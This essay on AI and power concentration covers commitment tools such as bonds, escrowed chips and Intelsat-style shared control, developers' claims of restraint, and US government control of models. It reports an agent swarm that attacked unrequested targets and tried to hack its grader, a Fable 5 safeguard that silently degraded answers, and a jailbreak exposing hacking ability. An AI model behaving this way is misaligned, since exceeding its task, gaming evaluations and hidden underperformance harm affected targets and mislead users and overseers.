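A penalty large enough to deter betrayal today may be too small later. Suppose A could gain 10 by betraying B but would forfeit a bond of 15 held by a third party. Betrayal would leave A 5 worse off, so the bond deters it. If AI then raises the gain to 100, betrayal would leave A 85 better off. A bond of 120 would cover the larger gain, but only if A could not take it back. If A had a 30% chance of seizing the bond by force, its expected loss from betrayal would be 84, less than the 100 it would gain.

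Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Economic growth would make it worse, because a sum that is enormous now might seem trivial to a country AI had made many times richer. They suggest the bond could grow with the economy, or consist of things AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

The type shift problem is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may grow more ambitious as domination becomes possible. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. B loses 200 if A dominates it and 20 if it fights, so its expected loss from waiting is 200*p*. It therefore waits only if *p* is at most 10% (20/200). A 1% chance of such a change each year would bring *p* to about 9.6% in a decade, just under that limit.

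Patell and Guest say that a change in a government's aims can undermine even a promise with a penalty attached. But a penalty large enough to stop an aggressive government would also stop a restrained one that later became aggressive. A change of aims is therefore dangerous mainly when the penalty is too small, or when the new leaders value domination more than the penalty's designers expected.

These figures assume that B is certain A will gain the advantage. Suppose B instead sees a 40% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that A would obtain it if it is. The combined chance is 20%, and B could then wait even if it thought A was 50% likely to misuse its power. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons, in Kreps and colleagues, is that AGI will not free any state from the threat of retaliation. If that is right and B's leaders believe it, A has much less reassuring to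 do. B may also expect to catch up within a few years, so that A's restraint has to last only until then. Patell and Guest think real conditions are closer to this uncertain case, but the uncertainty may not last if AI keeps improving and one country stays well ahead.

### Pledges

Private companies build the leading American models, but a company's promise would not bind the government. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon already buys AI from several developers, and that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power. Most of the tools Patell and Guest consider therefore need the government to take part.

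A public pledge is the easiest of these tools to use. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, both in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Breaking a new pledge about AI would damage American leaders' reputations. But voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if their country gained from it, and other governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them.

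Foreign governments and their intelligence services would have to check an American pledge against American conduct, and they would find evidence against it. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the US National Security Strategy's claim that AI "will decide the future of military power". In *Rethinking the AI Arms Race*, Quaranto cites a Pentagon strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects audiences to believe actions over words when the two conflict, and to revise a country's reputation slowly. Mazarr would have the United States support its pledges with visible restraint in using new AI capabilities. That restraint would be better evidence than words, but the United States would be showing it while it still had rivals to fear, so it might not indicate how the country would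 act without them.

### Limits on models and chips

The government and developers could also write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. A model trained to follow such a document might refuse to help overthrow a foreign government even if its operator asked. This training sometimes fails, and anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can easily undo it. The rule would also need to make clear which actions it covers. A model might refuse to help plan an invasion, but it is less clear whether it should help design economic sanctions.

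Inspectors would have to confirm that the model in use was the one they had tested, that nobody had retrained it, and that no other powerful model existed in secret. China would want the inspectors to be experts it trusted, but the United States would fear that those experts would learn how to build the model.

Limits built into chips could be harder to remove. Some engineers propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which would control what AI chips can do, but the technology might take several years to develop. Engineers from both sides would have to examine the chips for tampering and search for data centres using chips without these controls. Even with reliable limits on dangerous capabilities, a model that cannot design weapons may still do general research that others use to make weapons.

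Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, think AI is unusually hard to inspect because its civilian and military uses look alike. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware. Companies might join to get access to government contracts and avoid being shut out of rich markets. Rivals could then see more of each other's military AI, but the distinguishing features would not limit its power.

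### Checks inside government

A government can make it harder for its own leaders to order an attempt at domination. Patell and Guest suggest appointing military and political leaders with records of restraint, and tightly limiting access to any AI model without the usual safeguards. They also want Congress to have more control over the use of force. American presidents have sometimes begun limited attacks without its approval and reported them within 48 hours. A bill introduced in 2014 would have strengthened consultation between the president and Congress, but only for combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

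Secrecy rules leave other gaps in congressional oversight. A president can limit notice of some covert operations to eight congressional leaders, and the defence secretary can restrict details of certain weapons programmes to a few legislators and staff. Patell and Guest would narrow these exceptions for AI weapons.

Foreigners can read a new law, but only Congress and government officials could check whether secret programmes complied. Beijing would therefore have to trust American legislators to stop an act that might benefit their own country. The law might even alarm Beijing, which could take it as a sign that the United States already had such weapons.

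### Assets in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it tried to dominate another country. If it got them back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to act. Patell and Guest therefore suggest housing American AI chips abroad indefinitely while letting Americans use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

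The host would need its own evidence of a breach, and inspectors from rival countries would need to know that the chips were there and that the United States had no replacements. The United States would want a friendly host, while China would want one prepared to destroy American property despite American pressure not to. Few countries would satisfy both. Chips abroad might also be easier to attack, and Mueller points out that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

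An automatic system would not need a willing host. It could, for example, cut power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The UN sanctions on Iran worked similarly, returning after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But that process took place in public over weeks. A system that acted within minutes could shut down American defences because it malfunctioned or because an enemy faked evidence of a strike.

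### Removing the option to dominate

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes domination impossible or extremely difficult. A state might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for domination or always refuse to use them. It might also build "active shields", the engineer Eric Drexler's idea for weapons that fire only in response to an attack. A weapon that works only inside its owner's territory would be simpler, because it would have to detect its location but wouldn't have to determine who started a war.

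If such a guarantee worked, B would not need to know A's type or the size of any penalty. But B would have to verify the whole arsenal, because a few unrestricted weapons could defeat the purpose. Experts from both sides would have to examine the locks, and each government would have a reason to favour a design it secretly knew how to fool. Existing electronic locks on nuclear weapons are only a partial precedent, since they do not bind the government that owns the weapons.

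A restricted AI system could also help build an unrestricted one, so the guarantee would have to require each system to help build only successors with the same limits. Nobody knows how to make that reliable over many generations of systems.

Patell and Guest hope that several weak measures could be enough together. But the measures may also fail together, because a country strong enough to seize its assets from escrow would also care less about its reputation, and its legislature might be less willing to object to a nearly certain victory.

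### Sharing benefits and control

A powerful actor can also give other countries a share in advanced AI. In the example above, B waits only if A is at most 10% likely to turn aggressive. If peace also brought B benefits worth 10, the limit would rise to about 14%. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only while the recipient behaves well. Such rewards give B a reason not to attack, but A could still end them once it no longer fears B. Shared control could restrict A more directly.

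The United States shared control of an important technology in 1964, when it founded Intelsat with its partners to run a global communications satellite system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how the votes were divided. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nobody could outvote it. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members holding 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so if they sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

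The founders also agreed to renegotiate. The new terms of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management from an American company to Intelsat itself. The United States had the technology to go ahead alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and needed consent for ground stations abroad. Intelsat shows that a leading state can keep a promise to give up its majority. But telephone satellites gave the United States no way to conquer the other members, so it had much less to gain from betraying them than it might with AI.

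Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model. The United States would found the project with eight other countries, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Outside countries that stopped training frontier models would share another 10% and receive cheap but restricted access, along with a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

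The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major ones, such as the AI's basic goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The second condition matters because the United States could reach two-thirds alone. Companies could buy equity but not vote, so if they bought the whole 23% available to them and only countries' shares counted, the American share of the vote would rise to about 68%.

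Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and the leaders of all nine would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. These safeguards could restrain an American government that ignored a vote. Engineers from the other founders would have to confirm that the switches worked and that nobody kept a complete copy of the weights. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, where American forces could try to disable the switches before anyone used them.

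China could join but would not be a founder, and countries that refused to stop training frontier models would lose AI-related trade. Forethought concedes that the founding group is unjust to most of the world's people and that the plan would entrench American dominance, but thinks it may be the only feasible route to international control. Mueller suggests that even a project without China might reassure Beijing if America's partners moderated American conduct. Beijing might doubt that they would, because the eight other founders are all American allies or close security partners. A rival's power to refuse America would be better evidence of American restraint than an ally's, as with votes in the UN Security Council.

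### Does restraint concede too much?

Patell and Guest argue that giving up an advantage to reassure adversaries is meant to help the United States, because even a war it was likely to win would be extremely damaging. They note that at times during the Cold War it arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. This is a good answer to Americans who would object to the concession, if a preventive attack is a real danger. If rivals would not attack anyway, the United States would give up its advantage for protection it did not need.

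Rivals could also raise their demands. A promise not to destroy another state is modest, but the same tools could enforce a promise to abandon an ally. Patell and Guest leave open how to keep demands reasonable. Even the modest promise would need careful wording, because a government could justify an AI-enabled attack as helping another country to defend itself. The United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran in this way.

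Locking in rules is also an exercise of power, because whoever writes them decides for people who may never be able to change them. A rule to respect sovereignty, for example, would protect small countries from invasion but also shield governments that massacre their own citizens. A strict version could have stopped an AI from assisting NATO's campaign over Kosovo. Patell and Guest warn that the technique could preserve malicious principles as easily as good ones, and that developers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals prove dangerous.

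This objection is weaker when the limits are narrow. A weapon that cannot cross a border settles far less about the future than a principle built into every AI system. Rules can also expire. Forethought's draft treaty would replace its interim terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But by then the United States might lead a project that nobody could challenge, and it would have less reason to accept a smaller share than it had with Intelsat. An aggressive government could also wait for a temporary rule to lapse. Such a rule would still reassure a rival that expected to catch up before it lapsed. If the rival expected to remain behind, the two could agree on a permanent rule that they could change only by mutual consent, though either could then block the correction of a mistake.

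## AI developers that restrict, withhold or slow

A company's promise of restraint is open to the same doubt as a government's, because the company may keep it only while doing so suits its interests. The leading AI developers have made such promises from the start, and several were founded to guard against another developer.

### Companies founded to guard against other companies

Google bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than google" to do it first. That December, Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit.

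The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. The filings also show the founders turning the same suspicion on each other. In September 2017, while they were discussing a for-profit company, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and fellow founder Greg Brockman. Sutskever recalled Musk's fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and objected that the structure Musk wanted would let Musk create one himself. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motive.

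OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. OpenAI kept the right to decide which project qualified. In 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft, and around the end of 2020 its vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. Amodei said in a 2024 interview that he left because he thought it more productive to pursue his own vision of careful development than to argue with someone else's, and that the Microsoft deal was not the reason.

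*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the theory behind Anthropic as a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would build AI carefully and publish its safety methods, and other developers would copy them to compete for staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

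Anthropic therefore has a protective reason to want to lead, which outsiders can't easily distinguish from ambition. In a 2023 investor pitch that TechCrunch obtained, the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Musk founded xAI that year and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence the next, and each presented his company as a safer alternative to the existing ones. All these founders may have been sincere, but they responded to their fear of a competitor by starting another competing company.

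### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Claude Mythos Preview model, saying it was far better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

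Everyone who relies on the partners' software gains from the repairs. The partners also got a tool that their smaller competitors lacked. Two of the partners, Amazon and Google, are major investors in Anthropic. Anthropic got publicity and closer ties with some of the world's largest customers. Hospitals and governments outside the programme had to rely on Anthropic's choice of partners.

Limiting access to Mythos Preview made sense as protection if the model was as good at hacking as Anthropic said. Defenders need to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it, and a general release would have ended their head start. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The short restriction suggests that Anthropic did not want to keep the capability for a select group, although a company interested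 only in revenue would also have wanted to start selling. Anthropic would have given better evidence of its motive by giving up its own use of Mythos Preview, but it restricted only others' access.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Another Fable 5 safeguard caused more anger. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic accused of 'secret sabotage' as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities*, reported that the model would give weaker answers on certain AI development work without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the safeguard anticompetitive.

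A company concerned about safety could have had reasons for a hidden limit. AI that helps build better AI may improve faster than anyone can check it, and users find it harder to evade a limit they don't know about. But the same limit would hold back Anthropic's competitors and could mislead independent researchers. Someone who used Fable 5 to compare two training methods might conclude that one of them had failed, when the limit had made the model give a worse answer.

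Anthropic did much worse on equal treatment, one of the tests that WTO judges applied to the American shrimp ban. It was using its models to speed up its own research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company that believed AI-assisted research was too dangerous for its customers should also have limited its own use, or explained why that use was safer.

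Anthropic backtracked within two days of the launch (Dent, 2026, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*). Either concern for users' trust or fear of losing their business would explain the change. Telling users about a limit answers the charge of deception, but not the charge that the leading developer is holding others back. Unlike Iraq in 1981, the affected customers could protect themselves by switching to another supplier.

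The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. On this view, the company's sincerity makes the problem worse, because people who are sure of their good intentions have less reason to notice when a safety measure also benefits them. Jervis described the same failure in states that consider their own arms purely defensive.

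### Proposals to slow every developer

In September 2026, Amodei called on all leading developers to slow down. His main reasons were the faster pace of progress and an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his account, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

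The essay proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would admit outside evaluators and give them roughly the same access as an employee, as some banks do with government supervisors. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

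Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic can read this as an admission that the plan would preserve Anthropic's position. But an honest advocate of slowing down would say the same thing, because companies are unlikely to accept a plan that would weaken their position.

In May 2023, OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had similarly suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year, and that an international agency like the IAEA could inspect the most powerful systems. Less capable models would need no licences or audits. Altman also asked the US Senate to create a licensing agency. The next month, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law, so the company's public requests were stronger than some of its private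 ones. OpenAI is again among the companies that want to pace development, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge, but the case illustrates how competitors could use an agreement about the pace of technology to avoid an expensive improvement.

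Congress could exempt AI developers from antitrust law, but the risk of abuse would depend on the terms. An exemption for publishing shared safety tests would be hard to abuse. One that let companies privately agree on release dates could also let them keep prices high and newcomers out. The Defense Production Act offers a partial model, because it protects companies that make certain agreements at the government's request and under its supervision.

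### What Anthropic did alone

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, announced several measures that Anthropic had taken without waiting for others. By then outside evaluators had begun work inside the company. Admitting them is better evidence of a protective motive than a promise would be, because a developer that planned to dominate would have reason to avoid evaluators who could see its training methods and report incidents. But the evaluators' job is to examine safety, and they might not notice or report a plan to weaken competitors. Their findings may also help the company. For example, METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast might attract investors, even if it alarmed regulators.

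Anthropic also delayed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the company needed time to align the model better and protect its weights from theft. A company seeking dominance would also protect its weights, since theft could wipe out its lead. The transfer of more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security is harder to explain as a bid for dominance. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these staff include several of the company's most senior capability research leaders.

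Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei expects it to recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. Outsiders cannot tell when Anthropic would otherwise have begun training. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had reached a natural gap between models. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish the original schedule.

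Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. It had set no limit on its own use of Mythos Preview. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic can end its own wait at any time, so a company seeking dominance could adopt the same policy now and drop it once the stakes rose.

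Lifland modelled how much each measure would slow AI down. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 14-day wait has the larger effect because it interrupts the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, whereas the six-week delay lets that cycle continue with existing models.

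Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. The pause costs the company sales, but it can still use the unreleased models itself after the 14 days, and a company that wanted a private lead might prefer that arrangement. The longer such a pause lasts, the more outsiders need to know about how the company uses its models internally.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors may have responded to something else, or may have thought better safety would prevent a costly accident. Still, the rise makes it harder to argue that Anthropic made a large financial sacrifice.

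Another LessWrong commenter wrote that OpenAI had slowed down by a similar amount in the autumn because of safety problems, but gave no source. If it did, that would be weak evidence of its motive. A company that wanted to dominate would also stop training a system that attacked the wrong targets, because it could not rely on that system to serve its own ends. A delay before anything has gone wrong is stronger evidence, if outsiders can confirm that nothing had gone wrong.

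### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require outside evaluators to assess the most powerful models every 180 days. It would also let the Commerce Department ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model, initially for 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

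The department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no other agency could suspend a model.

AI safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July by a Republican and a Democrat. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim objects that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Judges would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. They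 would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell judges to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

The word "imminent" creates another difficulty, as it does in the law of self-defence. A 5% chance that a model will help kill a million people amounts to 50,000 expected deaths, but a judge might not call that risk imminent.

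*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said that the damage thresholds came from California law, that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and that the wording on state laws would change. He also said that Amodei's ideas on pacing were still too new to write into legislation. Anthropic had particular reason to fear abuse, because the government had forced it to withdraw two models in June. Its preference for a court is not suspicious in itself, because judges can protect every developer from an arbitrary official, but the one-sided list of harms is harder to defend.

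Amodei's November essay asked for considerably more than the draft.

| | Draft bill, last edited 29 September | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves an imminent risk | The government, through a defined administrative process |
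| State laws | Overrides state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation | States may go further in most areas |
| New models used for AI research | Some provisions on the risks of automated research | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first |

Anthropic may have listened to its critics, but it may also have asked lawmakers for less than it was advocating in public, since someone edited the draft more than two weeks after the first essay appeared. The next bill Anthropic circulates will be better evidence than either essay. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals received little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Congress may therefore not pass a bill soon.

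### The charge of regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. This is called regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

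Fixed costs support the charge because they weigh more heavily on smaller companies. Suppose the required evaluations cost a developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year and 4% for one that takes in $500 million. The leaked draft covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford.

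A slower pace could also make the leaders more profitable. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month until something better replaces it. The developer's profit is $1 billion if that happens after six months, but $4 billion if an industry-wide agreement delays it to nine. Anthropic now has public shareholders who would welcome this. It listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the second essay came less than two weeks later.

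Critics also distrust rules written by the companies they would regulate. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, warns that such proposals "tend to set the bar where the proposer can clear it". A company can do this through definitions and burdens of proof that few voters will read. Legislators who lack technical staff may then copy the company's wording because nobody else has offered a complete text.

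Anthropic's best answer is that some of its requests would make little sense for a company that wanted regulation to protect it. Regulated firms usually want compliance with a rule to protect them from lawsuits. Amodei wrote that obeying AI legislation should not protect developers from liability, and Cimino said that the October draft also preserved liability under state common law. Amodei had publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to override state AI laws without replacing them. When Sacks made his accusation, Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California law it had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. The leaked draft also uses a $500 million revenue threshold.

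The company can also point out that it accepted evaluators and a short waiting period when no law required either. Whether a compulsory wait would bind the leaders most depends on its wording. Amodei's version covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities" but does not specify the baseline. Suppose a rival matches the leader's new model two months later and the wait is three months. If the baseline is the best existing model, the rival can use its model at once, a month before the leader can use its own. If the baseline is each developer's previous model, both must wait and the leader keeps its two-month lead.

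The accusers have interests too. Sacks came to the White House from venture capital, and developers that oppose regulation save money if there is none. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the first on moral grounds and the second for profit. The bootleggers' support gave legislators a reason to check who would profit from each clause, though it did not show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. Legislators can check an AI bill in the same way without deciding what Amodei wants.

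Much of the US public already distrusts AI companies. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Pew did not ask about motive, and someone could doubt a company's competence but still believe it means well.

### Critics who want more restraint

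Other critics think Anthropic's measures do too little. Lifland supports mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, but predicts that even a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by only about two months. He wants a pause as soon as possible. Amodei considers one infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about the danger, modest measures could do harm by persuading legislators that the companies have the problem under control.

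Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to the Race to the Top itself. He argues that by trying to lead, Anthropic pushes other developers to build more powerful AI faster as well as to copy its safety practices. If those practices are still inadequate, he thinks this is a bad trade, especially since Amodei accepts that a company can also influence others from second place.

The LessWrong commenter who mentioned OpenAI's slowdown defended Anthropic with a simple comparison. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when someone else does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But Anthropic can't choose to be the company that builds it first. If it has a one-in-three chance of doing so, the chance of a good outcome if it stays in the race is (⅓ × 80%) + (⅔ × 60%), or about 67%. This is better than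 60% only if Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race much more dangerous. If the extra competition lowered each company's chance of success by ten points, the total would fall to about 57%, and the world would be safer without Anthropic in the race.

Nobody knows these probabilities, and every developer can assign itself the higher one. Altman reasoned in much the same way about Google in 2015.

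## Governments that take control of AI models in the name of safety

A government can settle which developer to trust by deciding who may release what. In 2026 the United States began to do this without passing a law. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, meaning developers need permission in practice. When Conner wrote in October, the administration had still not published its framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

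When a government takes control of an AI model in secret, it is hard to tell protection from a seizure of power. Anyone can check the decision if the government publishes a threshold and stops a model that crosses it, but if it acts by private letter, outsiders have little to judge it by except what they know of the officials' friends and enemies. Anthropic, which received such a letter in June, had been in a dispute with the same administration since February.

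### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed in February 2026, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage American systems. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes the blacklisting as retaliation.

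Each side accused the other of overreach. Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations. Voters can remove a president but not a software company, and the law already limits what the armed forces may do. Anthropic replied that the law did not yet account for AI's ability to combine scattered data into a profile of almost anyone, and that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own.

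A supplier can normally refuse a sale. Anthropic's refusal was much less than a veto because the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, and OpenAI signed a contract for classified work almost at once. A refusal would be closer to a veto if no other company could supply a comparable model. The Pentagon could also have escaped Anthropic's conditions by ending the contract. The designation went further, because it discouraged other defence contractors from using Anthropic's models. In March a federal judge in California suspended it as probable retaliation for the company's public criticism, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while the case continued.

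### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decide which models are "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners with officials.

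The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. An earlier draft had a 90-day window. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony after its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders objected to the draft. One objection was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

Hacking ability is sensible to test. An essay in Just Security argues that it suits a legal threshold because a model either exploits a software flaw or does not, whereas experts can keep arguing about whether a model would help build a biological weapon. But a developer cannot dispute a result if it does not know the standard. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that developers would have limited ability to challenge a designation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial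 Intelligence* (2026) pointed out the opposite weakness, that the developer of a dangerous model could decline to take part.

### The forced withdrawal of two models

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it also gave selected organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed an export licence to let any foreigner use either one. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

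Officials gave several reasons. Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would obtain the models. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said that another company had found a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official also wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its computer systems. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another official complained that the company had dismissed warnings and lost the government's trust. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said that officials had asked it to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes and had given no details.

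Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Administration officials said that the method unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anyone with Amazon's report could test that claim on public models. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong, before and after the company improved them. If so, that judgment weakened the department's case, although strong safeguards can still have a serious hole. Amazon had little reason to raise a false alarm because it is an investor in Anthropic, but it also sells competing models.

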